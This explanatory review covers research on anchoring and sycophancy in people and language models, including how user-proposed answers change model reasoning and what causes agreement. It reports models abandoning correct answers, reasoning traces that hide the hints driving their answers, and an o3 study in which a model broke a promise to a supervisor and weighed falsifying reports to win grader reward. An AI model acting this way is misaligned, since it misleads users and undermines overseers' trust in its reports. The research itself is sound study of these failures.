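The result is hard to reconcile with the weak or absent effects of random numbers in Schley and Weingarten's review. The difference may be that advice, even from a worthless source, proposes an answer to the question, whereas a number from a die is plainly unrelated to it. If so, warning a person that the user is guessing would not be enough to keep the user's answer from influencing them.

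### Why people reveal their own guess

People often create this problem for their advisers. *The inclusion of anchors when seeking advice* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024) found that people who ask for advice about a quantity include a number of their own 20% to 50% of the time. In an example from OBHDP (2024), the journal that published the research, someone asks how long a project will take and adds, "Do you think 8 weeks is enough time?"

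In five preregistered studies with 6,981 participants, Reif and colleagues found that people asking for advice were more likely to include their own estimate if they wanted to appear capable and hard-working, and less likely if they wanted to avoid influencing the adviser. Including an estimate did make a better impression, but it reduced the benefit of averaging the two opinions, because the adviser's estimate then shared some of the seeker's error.

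The average of two estimates can become less accurate even when the adviser's own estimate improves. Suppose a project will take 11 weeks, you think 8, and a colleague working alone would say 14. The average of your estimates is exactly right. If hearing your estimate first moves your colleague a third of the way towards it, they will say 12. Your colleague is now off by one week instead of three, but the average has fallen to 10.

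Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025), in *What's Accessible Is Expressible*, found in two preregistered studies with 2,109 participants that the more people engaged with a decision before asking for advice, the more often they included their own estimate. So the usual recommendation to think first and then ask can backfire. Larrick (2026), in the talk abstract *Including anchors when seeking advice*, gives effortful deliberation and the wish to make a good impression as the two main reasons people include their estimates. The proposed answers an adviser hears may therefore be more considered than the ones people keep to themselves. If careful thought makes people more accurate, such answers deserve more weight than the average person's guess, though these studies examined when people share an estimate, not whether the shared ones are better.

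People can avoid influencing an adviser by mentioning that they have worked out an estimate without revealing it. Reif and colleagues call this a preparation signal, and in their test it seemed to make a similarly good impression, as Roberto (2025) describes in *How to Ask for Advice (and Why Many Ask Incorrectly)*. A student could do the same with a chatbot by writing, "I have an answer, but I'd like to see yours first."

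### Suggested diagnoses and sentences

Professionals often see someone else's answer before they form their own. For example, a judge hears the prosecutor's sentencing demand before deciding on a sentence. The review chapter *Anchoring effect* describes a study by Englich and Mussweiler in which these demands influenced even trial judges with an average of more than 15 years' experience.

The evidence from medicine is more mixed. In *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners' referral question* (2022), Staal, Speelman and colleagues gave medical interns six fictional referral letters from a family doctor. Two letters suggested the correct diagnosis, two a plausible wrong one, and two only described the main complaint. The researchers expected the interns to follow the suggestions, including the wrong ones.

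| | No suggestion | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Confidence (0 to 10) | 6.23 | 6.21 | 6.36 |
| Time to diagnose (seconds) | 120 | 134 | 140 |
| Other diagnoses considered | 1.85 | 1.52 | 1.42 |

The suggestions had no significant effect on accuracy, confidence or time. The main analysis included only 39 interns, each with two cases of each kind, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on accuracy. The results also varied between cases. A twisted ovary was recognised by 6 of 12 interns when the letter suggested it, compared with 2 of 12 without a suggestion. But in two other cases, interns given a correct suggestion were less accurate.

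The study found no effect on the interns' final diagnoses, but they listed fewer alternatives after any suggestion, right or wrong. Staal and colleagues don't know whether the shorter lists were worse or just more focused. A short list could matter later if the illness changes course and the doctor has to reconsider.

van den Berge, Mamede and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, asked whether doctors learn to distrust a poor source. They gave 38 trainee specialists in internal medicine eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis, and 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree. Half of the doctors saw four correct suggestions followed by four wrong ones, and the other half saw the wrong ones first. The researchers expected a run of correct suggestions to make doctors too trusting and a run of wrong ones to make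 them too suspicious. Neither happened. Those who had just seen four correct suggestions rejected 2.53 of the four wrong ones on average, while those who saw the wrong ones first rejected 2.16, a difference in the opposite direction to the prediction.

The doctors accepted about 80% of the correct suggestions. The article reports that they also accepted 52% of the wrong ones, but its scores imply about 41%. Either figure is high given the results of a pilot study, in which 15 similar participants saw the same cases without suggestions. On the four cases that had wrong suggestions in the main study, they made 3.27 correct diagnoses on average, or 82%. Rejecting a wrong diagnosis should be easier than finding the right one, so the suggestions probably misled some of the doctors.

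The null result may not apply to doctors who know a source's record. The doctors in this study could learn that the source was poor only by noticing that its suggestions didn't fit the cases, and four cases may have been too few for that. The models in Shapira and colleagues' experiments did respond to a source's reliability, but their prompts gave it as a percentage.

### What carries over to a model

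The findings about advice seekers apply most directly, because the users of a model are people. They may have less wish to impress a machine than a human adviser, but an answer that someone has spent an hour on will still be on their mind when they write the question. Whether users work out an answer before or after reading the model's reply also affects what they do with the reply. A student who works out 9/25 first is like the people in Rader and colleagues' more accurate group, provided that the model's answer doesn't depend on the student's.

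The findings about how people respond to anchors and advice are less certain to apply to models. The proposed explanations involve human recall and effort, and they are in doubt even for humans. A model that learned from human writing might show the same pattern for a different reason, or might not show it, so researchers have to measure anchoring in models separately.

That measurement is easier to make with a model than with a person, because the same model can also answer in the neutral condition. A person who has seen the wheel stop at 65 can no longer give the estimate they would have given without seeing it. Tversky and Kahneman therefore had to compare groups, and their medians don't show how far the wheel moved any one participant's estimate. With a model, an experimenter can ask each version of a question many times, average out the random variation, and measure the effect on that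 question.

Someone who guesses 39 and then hears 41 remembers the 39 and the reasons for it, but a model has no memory of a separate first judgment unless a program puts that judgment in its input. To have a model guess before it receives advice, as Rader and colleagues' participants did, it is therefore not enough to tell it to answer first. The advice has to be kept out of its input until it has guessed.

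Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel had to hide the name of the food to stop students from favouring their own opinion. With a model, a program can hide the first answer from the model, as Kumaran and colleagues did. If the answers are numbers, the program can also average them, which in the calorie study worked better than leaving the final estimate to the students.

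## What a proposed answer does to a model's reasoning

Comparison with the neutral condition shows how much a proposed answer changes a model's final answer, but not how it affects the reasoning beforehand. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before it replies, and in doing so it could find the user's mistake or argue in favor of it.

### Whether reasoning undoes the pull

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, gave six models about 3,100 questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and general knowledge. They first recorded each model's own answer. They then added "I think the answer might be", followed by a wrong option the model had not chosen, and counted how often the model switched to it. They ran this test twice on each model, once telling it to answer directly and once telling it to reason step by step first. The table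 shows how often the models gave up a correct answer.

| Model | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5% | 25.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 38.3% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9% | 14.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1% | 17.2% |
| o3-mini | 5.5% | 1.3% |

Reasoning helped five of the models but made Claude 3.5 Sonnet twice as likely to give in to the user. All six models are old, and only o3-mini is a reasoning model. It generates hidden reasoning whatever the prompt says, so the difference between its two figures probably reflects whether it also wrote out its steps in the reply.

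The models switched more often when their own answer had been wrong, and most switched more often when the suggestion came from "a Stanford professor". Both tendencies could be warranted, but the suggested option was always wrong, so the experiment can't show whether they were.

Results for three Chinese models were also mixed. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), Qwen was more likely to abandon a correct answer for the user's wrong one when reasoning was on, while DeepSeek and Doubao were less likely to do so. All three were more likely to adopt the wrong answer when they started out uncertain.

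If reasoning corrected the pull of a proposed answer, more reasoning should correct more of it. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested this prediction on seven models and six biases, including anchoring. In the anchoring test, the models picked a point on a numbered scale in management scenarios with or without an irrelevant number. The number pulled their choices towards it by an average of 16% of the scale's length, and this effect did not reliably shrink as the models reasoned for longer.

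Only five scenarios tested anchoring, however, and the models didn't reason for very long. Even when allowed 8,192 tokens, GPT-5.1 used about 118 on average and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 620. No model averaged much more than 3,400 on any scenario, so the result is weak evidence about a model that works on a problem for several minutes. Asking the models to repeat every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by about a tenth, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant.

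*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) found less anchoring in reasoning models. Some of its 100 questions came with an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican. Others first asked whether the answer was higher or lower than a given figure. DeepSeek-R1 showed clear anchoring on 25% of the questions and Qwen3 on 22%, compared with 27% for GPT-4o and 35% to 61% for smaller models. On the higher-or-lower questions, R1's answers moved by an average of 28% of the distance between the high and low figures, compared with 36% for people in the wheel of fortune experiment.

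The difference between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is small, and these models differ in many ways besides reasoning. Kraishan made a fairer comparison by testing each of two models with reasoning on and off, but used far fewer questions.

*Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of users' wrong suggestions, rather than irrelevant numbers, on five newer models that all reason before they answer. The questions were about images, including clock faces, maths diagrams and pathology slides. For each model, the researchers kept only the questions it had answered correctly by itself, then counted how often it switched to the user's answer.

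| Model | User says they believe the wrong answer | User states it as fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% |
| Grok 4.2 | 29% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 30% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 44% | 67% |

Trace length was not consistently related to whether a model switched. The flat statement was the most effective wording overall, the reverse of the order Dubois and colleagues found for matters of opinion. One reason may be that a model treats a flat statement as information about the image and a stated belief as something to check.

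Some of the correct answers the models gave up in these switches, perhaps many, were probably lucky guesses. The models switched most often on yes-or-no questions about pathology slides. On their own, they had answered only 53% to 66% of those correctly, and guessing would get about half right.

The way a user presents a wrong answer matters even on problems the model can solve. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on probability problems followed by a wrong answer in the form "In my opinion the right answer is..., because...". The most damaging of three presentations cut average performance by 34%, and the other two cut it by 11% and 7%. Some of the best models at these problems, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus, were highly vulnerable to misleading justifications written by another model. Being good at probability was only weak protection,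 so a model may be easier to mislead on the ball problem than it seems when the student gives a fluent argument for 9/25.

### When the model commits

A model might settle on the user's answer as soon as it reads the prompt and spend the trace filling in reasons, or it might change sides partway through. Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, looked for the sentence where the change happens. The test conversations had five turns. The user first talked about a worry or a personal stake, then asked a school science question and proposed a wrong answer. The method works as follows:

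1. Let the model write its trace, and split the trace into sentences.
2. Cut the trace just before one of the sentences, have the model finish it 20 times from there, and count how often it reaches the right answer.
3. Do the same with the cut just after that sentence.
4. Subtract the second result from the first. If 16 of 20 endings are right before the sentence and only 4 of 20 after it, the sentence has lowered accuracy by 60 percentage points.

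Duszenko calls a sentence a sycophantic anchor if it lowers accuracy by at least 50 points. The term is unrelated to anchoring on numbers. In one conversation, the user mentions that a tsunami destroyed their grandmother's village, asks what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates, and proposes "tidal waves and sedimentation". At first the model favours the right answer, earthquakes and volcanoes. In its fifth sentence, the model brings up the village and leans towards the user's answer, and the odds go from about 220 to 1 in favour of the right answer to about 11 to 1 against it.

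In a later version of the paper, Duszenko, Kazienko and Kocoń (2026) added three models. For the original model, they report that 87% of the traces ending in the user's wrong answer contained at least one highly influential sentence, compared with 13% of those ending in the right answer. They conclude that giving in to the user depends on individual pivotal sentences. Their counts are hard to reconcile with this, because the 1,462 sycophantic anchors average about ten for each trace that had any. Accuracy can't fall by 50 points ten times unless it recovers in between. Either the model wavered a lot, or many of these sentences were less decisive than they seem.

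The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token. They tested how well a probe could detect sycophancy at the end of the prompt and again at the end of the anchor sentence, on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

| Model | End of the prompt | End of the anchor |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B (the original model) | 55.1% | 72.9% |
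| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.2% | 74.1% |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | 66.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68.3% | 76.8% |

Sycophancy seems to depend partly on the prompt, because in three of the four models the probe did clearly better than chance before the reasoning began. Duszenko and colleagues conclude instead that sycophancy builds up during the reasoning and that the prompt doesn't determine it. But some of the probe's later improvement is to be expected, because by the end of an anchor the model may have written something like "I'm leaning towards tidal waves". In Falcon, a classifier that read only the text did better than the probe.

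Duszenko and colleagues tested very small models by current standards, and only on multiple-choice science questions. They used emotional conversations because a bare "I think it's X" did not reliably sway the models. But when Feng and colleagues used that kind of sentence, Llama 3.1 8B gave up a quarter of its correct answers, even when it reasoned first. The difficulty of the questions may explain the difference, because Duszenko and colleagues kept only questions that a model got right in most of ten attempts, and its answers to those were probably harder to change.

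Feng and colleagues also examined internal states with the tuned lens, a tool that translates a model's unfinished computation into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. In the three small open models they examined, the computation already leaned towards the user's answer before the model had written anything. Instructing the models to reason step by step weakened this lean even before they began reasoning.

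They then followed the lean through each trace. It grew in some traces and reversed in others, which they take as evidence that the prompt doesn't fix the outcome. But they had sorted the traces by final answer, so each group was bound to end up leaning towards the answer it gave. It is more informative that some traces began by leaning towards the opposite answer from the one they ended on.

The two studies are compatible if the user's answer makes the model lean toward it early on, and the reasoning then strengthens or overcomes that lean. Every conversation in Duszenko's dataset contained a wrong suggestion, so the model could lean toward the suggestion in all of them, and a probe could easily still be poor at predicting which ones will end in agreement.

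Other researchers have looked for anchoring in the model's layers, the successive stages of computation it runs through for every token it writes. An early layer is therefore not an early point in the trace. Huang and colleagues studied ten questions in Llama 3.1 8B and found that the anchor took effect before the middle layers. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) traced 100 questions through four small models, which answered with a single letter, without reasoning. The effect was concentrated in earlier layers in the Llama models but in middle and late layers in the Qwen models.

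Within each model, low and high anchors worked through largely the same connections. But the connections that mattered most in an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to follow instructions) did not always matter as much in the original. For low anchors in Qwen, a small set of connections chosen from the original model accounted for 92% of the effect in that model, while a set of the same size chosen from the tuned version accounted for 29%. A developer who found a way to block the anchor's effect would therefore have to check it again after further training.

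Owusu and colleagues also cite earlier work by Owusu and Feldman, which found that confidently wrong models could resist an anchor, while models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that models switched more often when their own answer had been wrong.

Islam and colleagues tested whether correcting the trace would correct the answer. They took questions on which a model had given way to every form of suggestion, left the user's wrong answer in the prompt, and replaced the model's trace with the correct one it had written without a suggestion. The model then wrote only the final answer. On the maths problems, 79.2% of the answers became correct again, but on the pathology slides only 31.4% did. They could run this test on only three models. The maths result supports blinding, because it suggests that reasoning written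 without the user's answer can keep the final answer correct even if the model sees the user's answer before it finishes. The effect is much weaker when the model doesn't have to derive the answer in steps.

### Whether the trace mentions the user's answer

In 2023 Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed that a chain of thought can give plausible reasons for an answer that came from a cue in the prompt, without mentioning the cue. In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in reasoning models' prompts and, in cases where a hint changed the answer, checked whether the trace mentioned it. Kraishan notes that the models mentioned the hint only a minority of the time, and according to Islam and colleagues, the models were especially unlikely to disclose sycophantic cues.

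Some open models tested in 2026 mention hints much more often, but usually not in the reply that users read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced a model. The model mentioned the hint in both the trace and the reply in 32.4% of cases, only in the trace in 55.4%, only in the reply in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. In *Lie to Me* (2026), one model, GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its replies.

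These percentages depend heavily on what counts as a mention. The 10,506 cases were sorted by keywords, which can pick up passing references that explain nothing. *Lie to Me* reports an overall disclosure rate of 82.6% under one scoring method and 69.7% under another, which used Claude Sonnet as the judge. For hints that appealed to sycophancy, the judge's figure was 43 points lower.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as acknowledging a hint. Under the instructions in *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), a trace containing the sentence "Your initial thought of (C) was incorrect; the answer is (A)" would count. It would not count under those in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which require the model to give the user's suggestion as a reason for its own answer. Under this stricter rule, a trace that mentions the user's suggestion of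 B and then argues for B on its merits doesn't count either. Acknowledgment rates from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies use the same rule.

### Arguments that follow from the answer

When a trace argues for the answer a user proposed, readers can't easily tell whether the reasoning led the model to that answer or the model started from the answer and built an argument for it. Feng and colleagues compared traces written with and without a suggestion and found little difference in length, sentence structure or tone. In traces that ended in the user's wrong answer, the most common flaw was a sudden switch to that answer in the conclusion, after reasoning that supported another answer or none. Less often, the model made a calculation error or invented a fact. On questions of opinion, it tended to give only the advantages of the user's choice.

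In an example from *CRoS* (2026), seven versions of a model had to continue a number sequence. All seven gave the right answer, 1, when the prompt had no hint. When it contained a hint that the answer was 0, they all switched to 0, and most wrote an explanation of why 0 came next without mentioning the hint.

The text of a trace still affects the reply. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted hints into traces. Certain items that appeared in over 99% of ordinary replies then appeared in fewer than 15% of replies from the Qwen models. DeepSeek-R1's replies changed less. Islam and colleagues' experiment with restored traces also shows this effect. So a trace can cause the final answer and still be a rationalisation, because the user's answer can influence what the model writes in the trace.

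Suppose the student asks about the balls and the model replies, "the two draws are independent, so multiply 3/5 by 3/5". The multiplication is correct, and the reply looks as if the model reached 9/25 on its own. Whatever prompted the argument, a student who checks each step can still find that the draws are not independent.

A pharmacist who can't check the model's account of a rare drug interaction is in a weaker position than someone who can. If the model would have argued for whichever answer the pharmacist proposed, its argument is no evidence that the answer is right, though its length and detail may make it more convincing than a bare "yes".

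The pharmacist also can't assume that the model reached its answer independently just because the reply doesn't mention the proposed one. Suppose that a model agrees with its users in 100 replies, and that the user's answer was decisive in 30 of them. Assume that the other 70 replies and their traces never mention the user's answer, and that the 30 follow the pattern in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, so that only 10 of those replies mention it. A reader who discards those 10 would keep 90 replies, and the user's answer would have been decisive in 20 of them, or 22%.

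A reader who could search the full traces would do much better: only about 4 of the 74 replies they kept would be echoes, or 5%. But that estimate depends on the generous keyword count. If the traces mentioned the user's answer in only 30% of the cases where it was decisive, 21 of the 91 replies kept would be echoes, or 23%, and searching the traces would be no better than reading the replies. OpenAI's users can't search the full traces because they see at most a summary.

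Training can make disclosure more common. In the number sequence example, the model trained with the CRoS method wrote that the next number should be 0 "to match the provided answer". The user can see from this that the 0 came from the hint, but they would have to ask again without the hint to get the 1.

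## Whether models agree because they misjudge evidence or because they seek approval

When a student proposes 9/25 and a model changes its answer from 3/10 to match, the model may have treated the student's belief as stronger evidence than it was, or it may have agreed because people reward agreement. The reply is the same either way, but the remedy differs. A model that misjudges evidence needs training in how much weight to give a user's belief. That training may not help a model that seeks approval, because it may already judge the evidence correctly, so its developers need to stop rewarding agreement.

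Social psychologists drew a similar distinction for people. *FIGS* (2026), a method for evaluating sycophancy over several turns, takes it from work by Deutsch and Gerard in 1955. Under informational influence, people accept what others say as evidence about the world. Under normative influence, they conform in order to be accepted. The two explanations lead to different predictions about a model:

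| Test | If the model misjudges evidence | If it seeks the user's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the user proposes B | It moves towards B, and further if the source seems reliable | It moves less than it would for the user |
| The user hopes for B but doesn't claim it is right | It keeps its answer | It moves towards B |
| The user will never see the answer | It moves as far as before | It moves less |

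Both explanations can also be true at different times. Training that rewards agreement could produce a model that gives users' claims too much weight, even if it no longer seeks approval.

### Where the approval account comes from

Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of responses. A preference model learns to predict those choices, and the chatbot then learns to write responses that the preference model scores highly. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra suggested that this kind of training could teach models to tell people what they want to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the cause of this behavior in the preference data.

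"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset published by Anthropic on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful responses.

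Sharma and colleagues then wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 rated a persuasive response that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the preference model usually rated it higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still rated the agreeable response higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging replies to someone else's mistake, so the false replies weren't flattering them. Human feedback can therefore reward agreement because raters can't tell that a reply is wrong.

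The effect of training was less clear. As Claude 2 learned from its preference model, it more often tailored feedback to what the user liked and repeated the user's mistakes. But the model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training probably contributed. When the researchers used the preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from an older model, agreement with users' wrong answers went down.

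Agreement in the training data may also have been deserved because the user was right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three datasets, including the one Sharma and colleagues used, and considered whether the user's claim was valid. In that dataset, people preferred the more agreeable response in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, with the rest tied. This gap of 10.6 points was the largest of the three datasets, and the smallest was 1.5. Within the dataset Sharma and colleagues used, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 for invalid claims about morals or relationships. The pattern isn't uniform, since people in another dataset, Chatbot Arena, favoured agreement with invalid claims about morals or relationships by 23.4 points.

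Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding a model for agreeing with valid claims can still teach it to associate agreement in general with reward. If most users in the training data are right, a model that learns to agree will score well, and it may go on agreeing when a user is wrong. The approval account would then explain the training that led to the error, which the evidence account would describe.

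### Models that learn to side with their grader

Models also learn from automated graders, which can check whether code passes its tests or a maths answer is correct. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes a model act on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

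The researchers trained two copies of each version of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. Telling a model in the prompt what the grader wants is a poor test, because the model may disbelieve it or recognise an experiment. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. A model that serves its users should follow the users' preference in both cases, so the difference between the copies shows how far the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, that difference grew as training went on. It changed comparatively little when the documents gave users and OpenAI's leadership opposing preferences, with no grader involved.

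In another test, a model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from its documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. With those preferences reversed, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

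So training can produce a model that acts on what it believes will earn reward. But earning reward doesn't always mean pleasing the user. If an automated grader rewards only the correct answer to the ball problem, a model that seeks reward should answer 3/10 even when the user proposes something else. If the reward comes from people's ratings, the model may earn it by pleasing the user. Most of the tests involved coding, though one had the model decide whether to falsify regulatory reports. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might reason about graders in tasks that resemble its training but rely on rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat. Their results make approval-seeking a realistic possibility, but they don't show that it explains why models give in to users on factual questions.

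### The same false claim from different sources

Shapira and colleagues argue that models give in to users on facts mostly because they weigh evidence incorrectly. They tested two versions of GPT-5.6 (Terra and Luna) and two Claude models (Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). They gave each model multiple-choice questions it had previously answered correctly and added a sentence endorsing the wrong option that another model found most plausible.

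The sentence might say that the user believed the answer was B, or that a friend, a professor or a standard textbook had given that answer. All of these sources swayed the models, but credible sources did so far more often than the user, and a source's influence rose with its stated accuracy. The effect was particularly strong when a lookup tool returned the wrong answer, and for most models it was nearly as strong when the user merely reported the tool's result.

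When the user endorsed one wrong answer and a credible source endorsed another, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin. A model mainly trying to please the user should have sided with the user more often. But models did follow a user's statement "I believe the answer is B" more often than the same answer attributed to an unnamed third party. This could be approval-seeking, but it could also be sensible, since a user's own belief may be better evidence than a secondhand report of what a friend said.

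The comparison of the two Claude models also favours the evidence account. Opus 5 followed users less often than Sonnet 5 did (21% against 78%), but it also followed a credible source less often (27% against 98%). If Opus differed only in seeking less approval from users, it should have remained open to other sources. Sonnet also distinguished more sharply between the user and the better source, even though it followed users more often. Opus may have been more confident in its own answers. But when the researchers added instructions against sycophancy to the same model, the drop in following the user was closely correlated with the drop in following the source (0.87 among the four models), and differences in confidence between models can't explain that.

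The evidence account explains deference to wishes less well because, as *FIGS* notes, a speaker's wish for an answer is not evidence that it is true. Shapira and colleagues included sentences such as "I'd be pleased if you said B" in tests of two small open models. The table shows how often the models gave up a correct answer, with and without an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable and to check the user's claims.

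| What the user did | Llama 3.1 8B | With the instruction | Qwen 2.5 7B | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an opinion | 57.4% | 21.8% | 51.3% | 48.3% |
| Expressed a wish | 57.7% | 4.3% | 73.6% | 41.8% |
| Argued for an answer | 89.7% | 79.2% | 72.1% | 70.1% |

The models yielded to wishes at least as much as to opinions, which is hard to explain as a misjudgment of evidence. Some of the wishes, such as "Please let it be B", might have read like orders to write a particular answer. The instruction reduced yielding to wishes much more than yielding to opinions, and had the least effect on yielding to arguments. This suggests that the models could distinguish a wish from a claim about the answer, and that they yielded partly to accommodate the user and partly because they treated what the user said as evidence. Both models are old, and newer ones may be less likely to go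 along with such wishes.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. Evidence alone doesn't easily explain this increase either, because a profile may show what the user would like to hear but seldom shows whether their claim is true. However, agreement also rose when the models saw a conversation with a different person, so a wish to please that particular user wasn't the only cause.

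### Shared weights

If a model uses the same process to follow a user and to follow a textbook, then damaging its ability to do one should damage its ability to do the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this by setting some of the weights in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to zero. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and uses in its computations.

The researchers collected 512 examples in which each model had given in to a user. For every weight *w*, they estimated how much less likely those responses would become if *w* were zero. The estimate is −*w* × ∂*ℓ*/∂*w*, where *ℓ* is a measure of error that rises as a response becomes less likely. They set aside the weights that mattered most to ordinary answers, then removed the 1,000 remaining weights with the highest estimates.

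Pruning the chosen weights cut the rate of giving in to users from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar sizes had almost no effect. The pruned models did about as well as before on most general tests, but they also responded less to reliable sources, even though the examples used to choose the weights included no such sources. When Llama was initially wrong and a reliable source gave the right answer, the source typically multiplied the odds of that answer by about 460 before pruning and by about 17 afterwards.

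Shapira and colleagues then chose a new set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. It shared 39% of its weights with the original set in Llama and 30% in Qwen. When they chose the original set again from different examples, 85% and 70% of the weights were the same, so the overlap was a little under half of what the method could have found if following users and following sources used identical weights. A set chosen for factual recall shared at most 1%. The two behaviours thus seem to rely partly on the same weights, though each may also use some of its own.

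Pruning did not consistently reduce overly positive feedback or emotional validation. Those behaviours may have a different cause, so evidence that models misjudge factual claims doesn't show that they flatter people for the same reason.

### Separable directions

Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared two notes endorsing the same wrong answer, one beginning "According to the verified source" and the other, in the user's voice, "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure". The note citing a source made seven of eight models give up 45% to 88% of their correct answers, and it had more effect than the user's note in most models.

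Instead of changing weights, Kumar and Chopra changed the signals that pass through the model. At each layer, a model's state is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adding the source's note shifts that point, and the average shift over many questions gives a source direction. The user's note gives a user direction in the same way. To remove a direction *v* of length 1 from a state *h*, they subtracted the part of the state that lies along it:

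*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often the model gave the wrong answer that each speaker endorsed.

| Model | Direction removed | Following the source | Following the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
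| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, removing the direction for the user or the source mainly affected agreement with that speaker. In OLMo-3.1, removing the user direction also mainly affected agreement with the user, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user just as much. In an older OLMo model, the researchers couldn't separate the source's effect from that of the model's general assistant persona, and they left that model out of their conclusion.

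These results are surprising because the two directions are almost the same, with a cosine similarity between 0.90 and 0.99, where 1 means identical. At a similarity of 0.95, removing the source direction also removes most of the shift that a user's claim produces, leaving a remainder about 31% as long as the original shift. That remainder distinguishes a user's claim from a source's, and in Qwen and GPT-OSS it seems to be enough to keep the model following the user.

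Kumar and Chopra also changed only the part that distinguishes a user from a source, without changing the prompt. Shifting a source's claim towards the signal for a user removed 55% to 61% of the difference in how strongly the three models followed the two speakers. The reverse shift made them follow the user more. The large part that the directions share also matters. When a direction derived from sources' endorsements of trivia answers was added to GPT-OSS during longer conversations, the model gave in to users 91% of the time, up from 39%.

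Two signals can therefore have separable directions but rely on the same weights. Pruning those weights would weaken the effects of both signals, while removing one direction would leave the other signal working. Kumar and Chopra tentatively suggest something similar, with a large shared signal that someone endorsed an answer and a smaller one for who endorsed it. The comparison isn't exact, since the two teams studied different models and Kumar and Chopra's user claimed to be an expert. Applying both methods to the same model would be a better test.

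Neither result shows why models agree with users. A separate signal for the user may have nothing to do with approval, because a model that weighs evidence well also has to keep track of who is speaking. Shared weights don't rule out approval-seeking, since training for approval could have strengthened mechanisms that the model uses for every source.

### When the user can't see the answer

People who agree in order to please someone often behave differently in private. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) defines sycophancy as the gap between a model's independent evaluation and what it tells the user. Shapira and colleagues looked for such a gap by comparing two prompts. One said that the user would see the answer and might respond, and the other said that only a private grader would see it. Both said that the score depended solely on factual correctness.

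The user's false claim shifted the models' answers by a similar amount in both conditions. To check that the models hadn't ignored the instructions, the researchers asked them who would receive the response and had them choose between two words, RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the response and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points either way. The models correctly identified who would receive the response and used that information when it affected their score.

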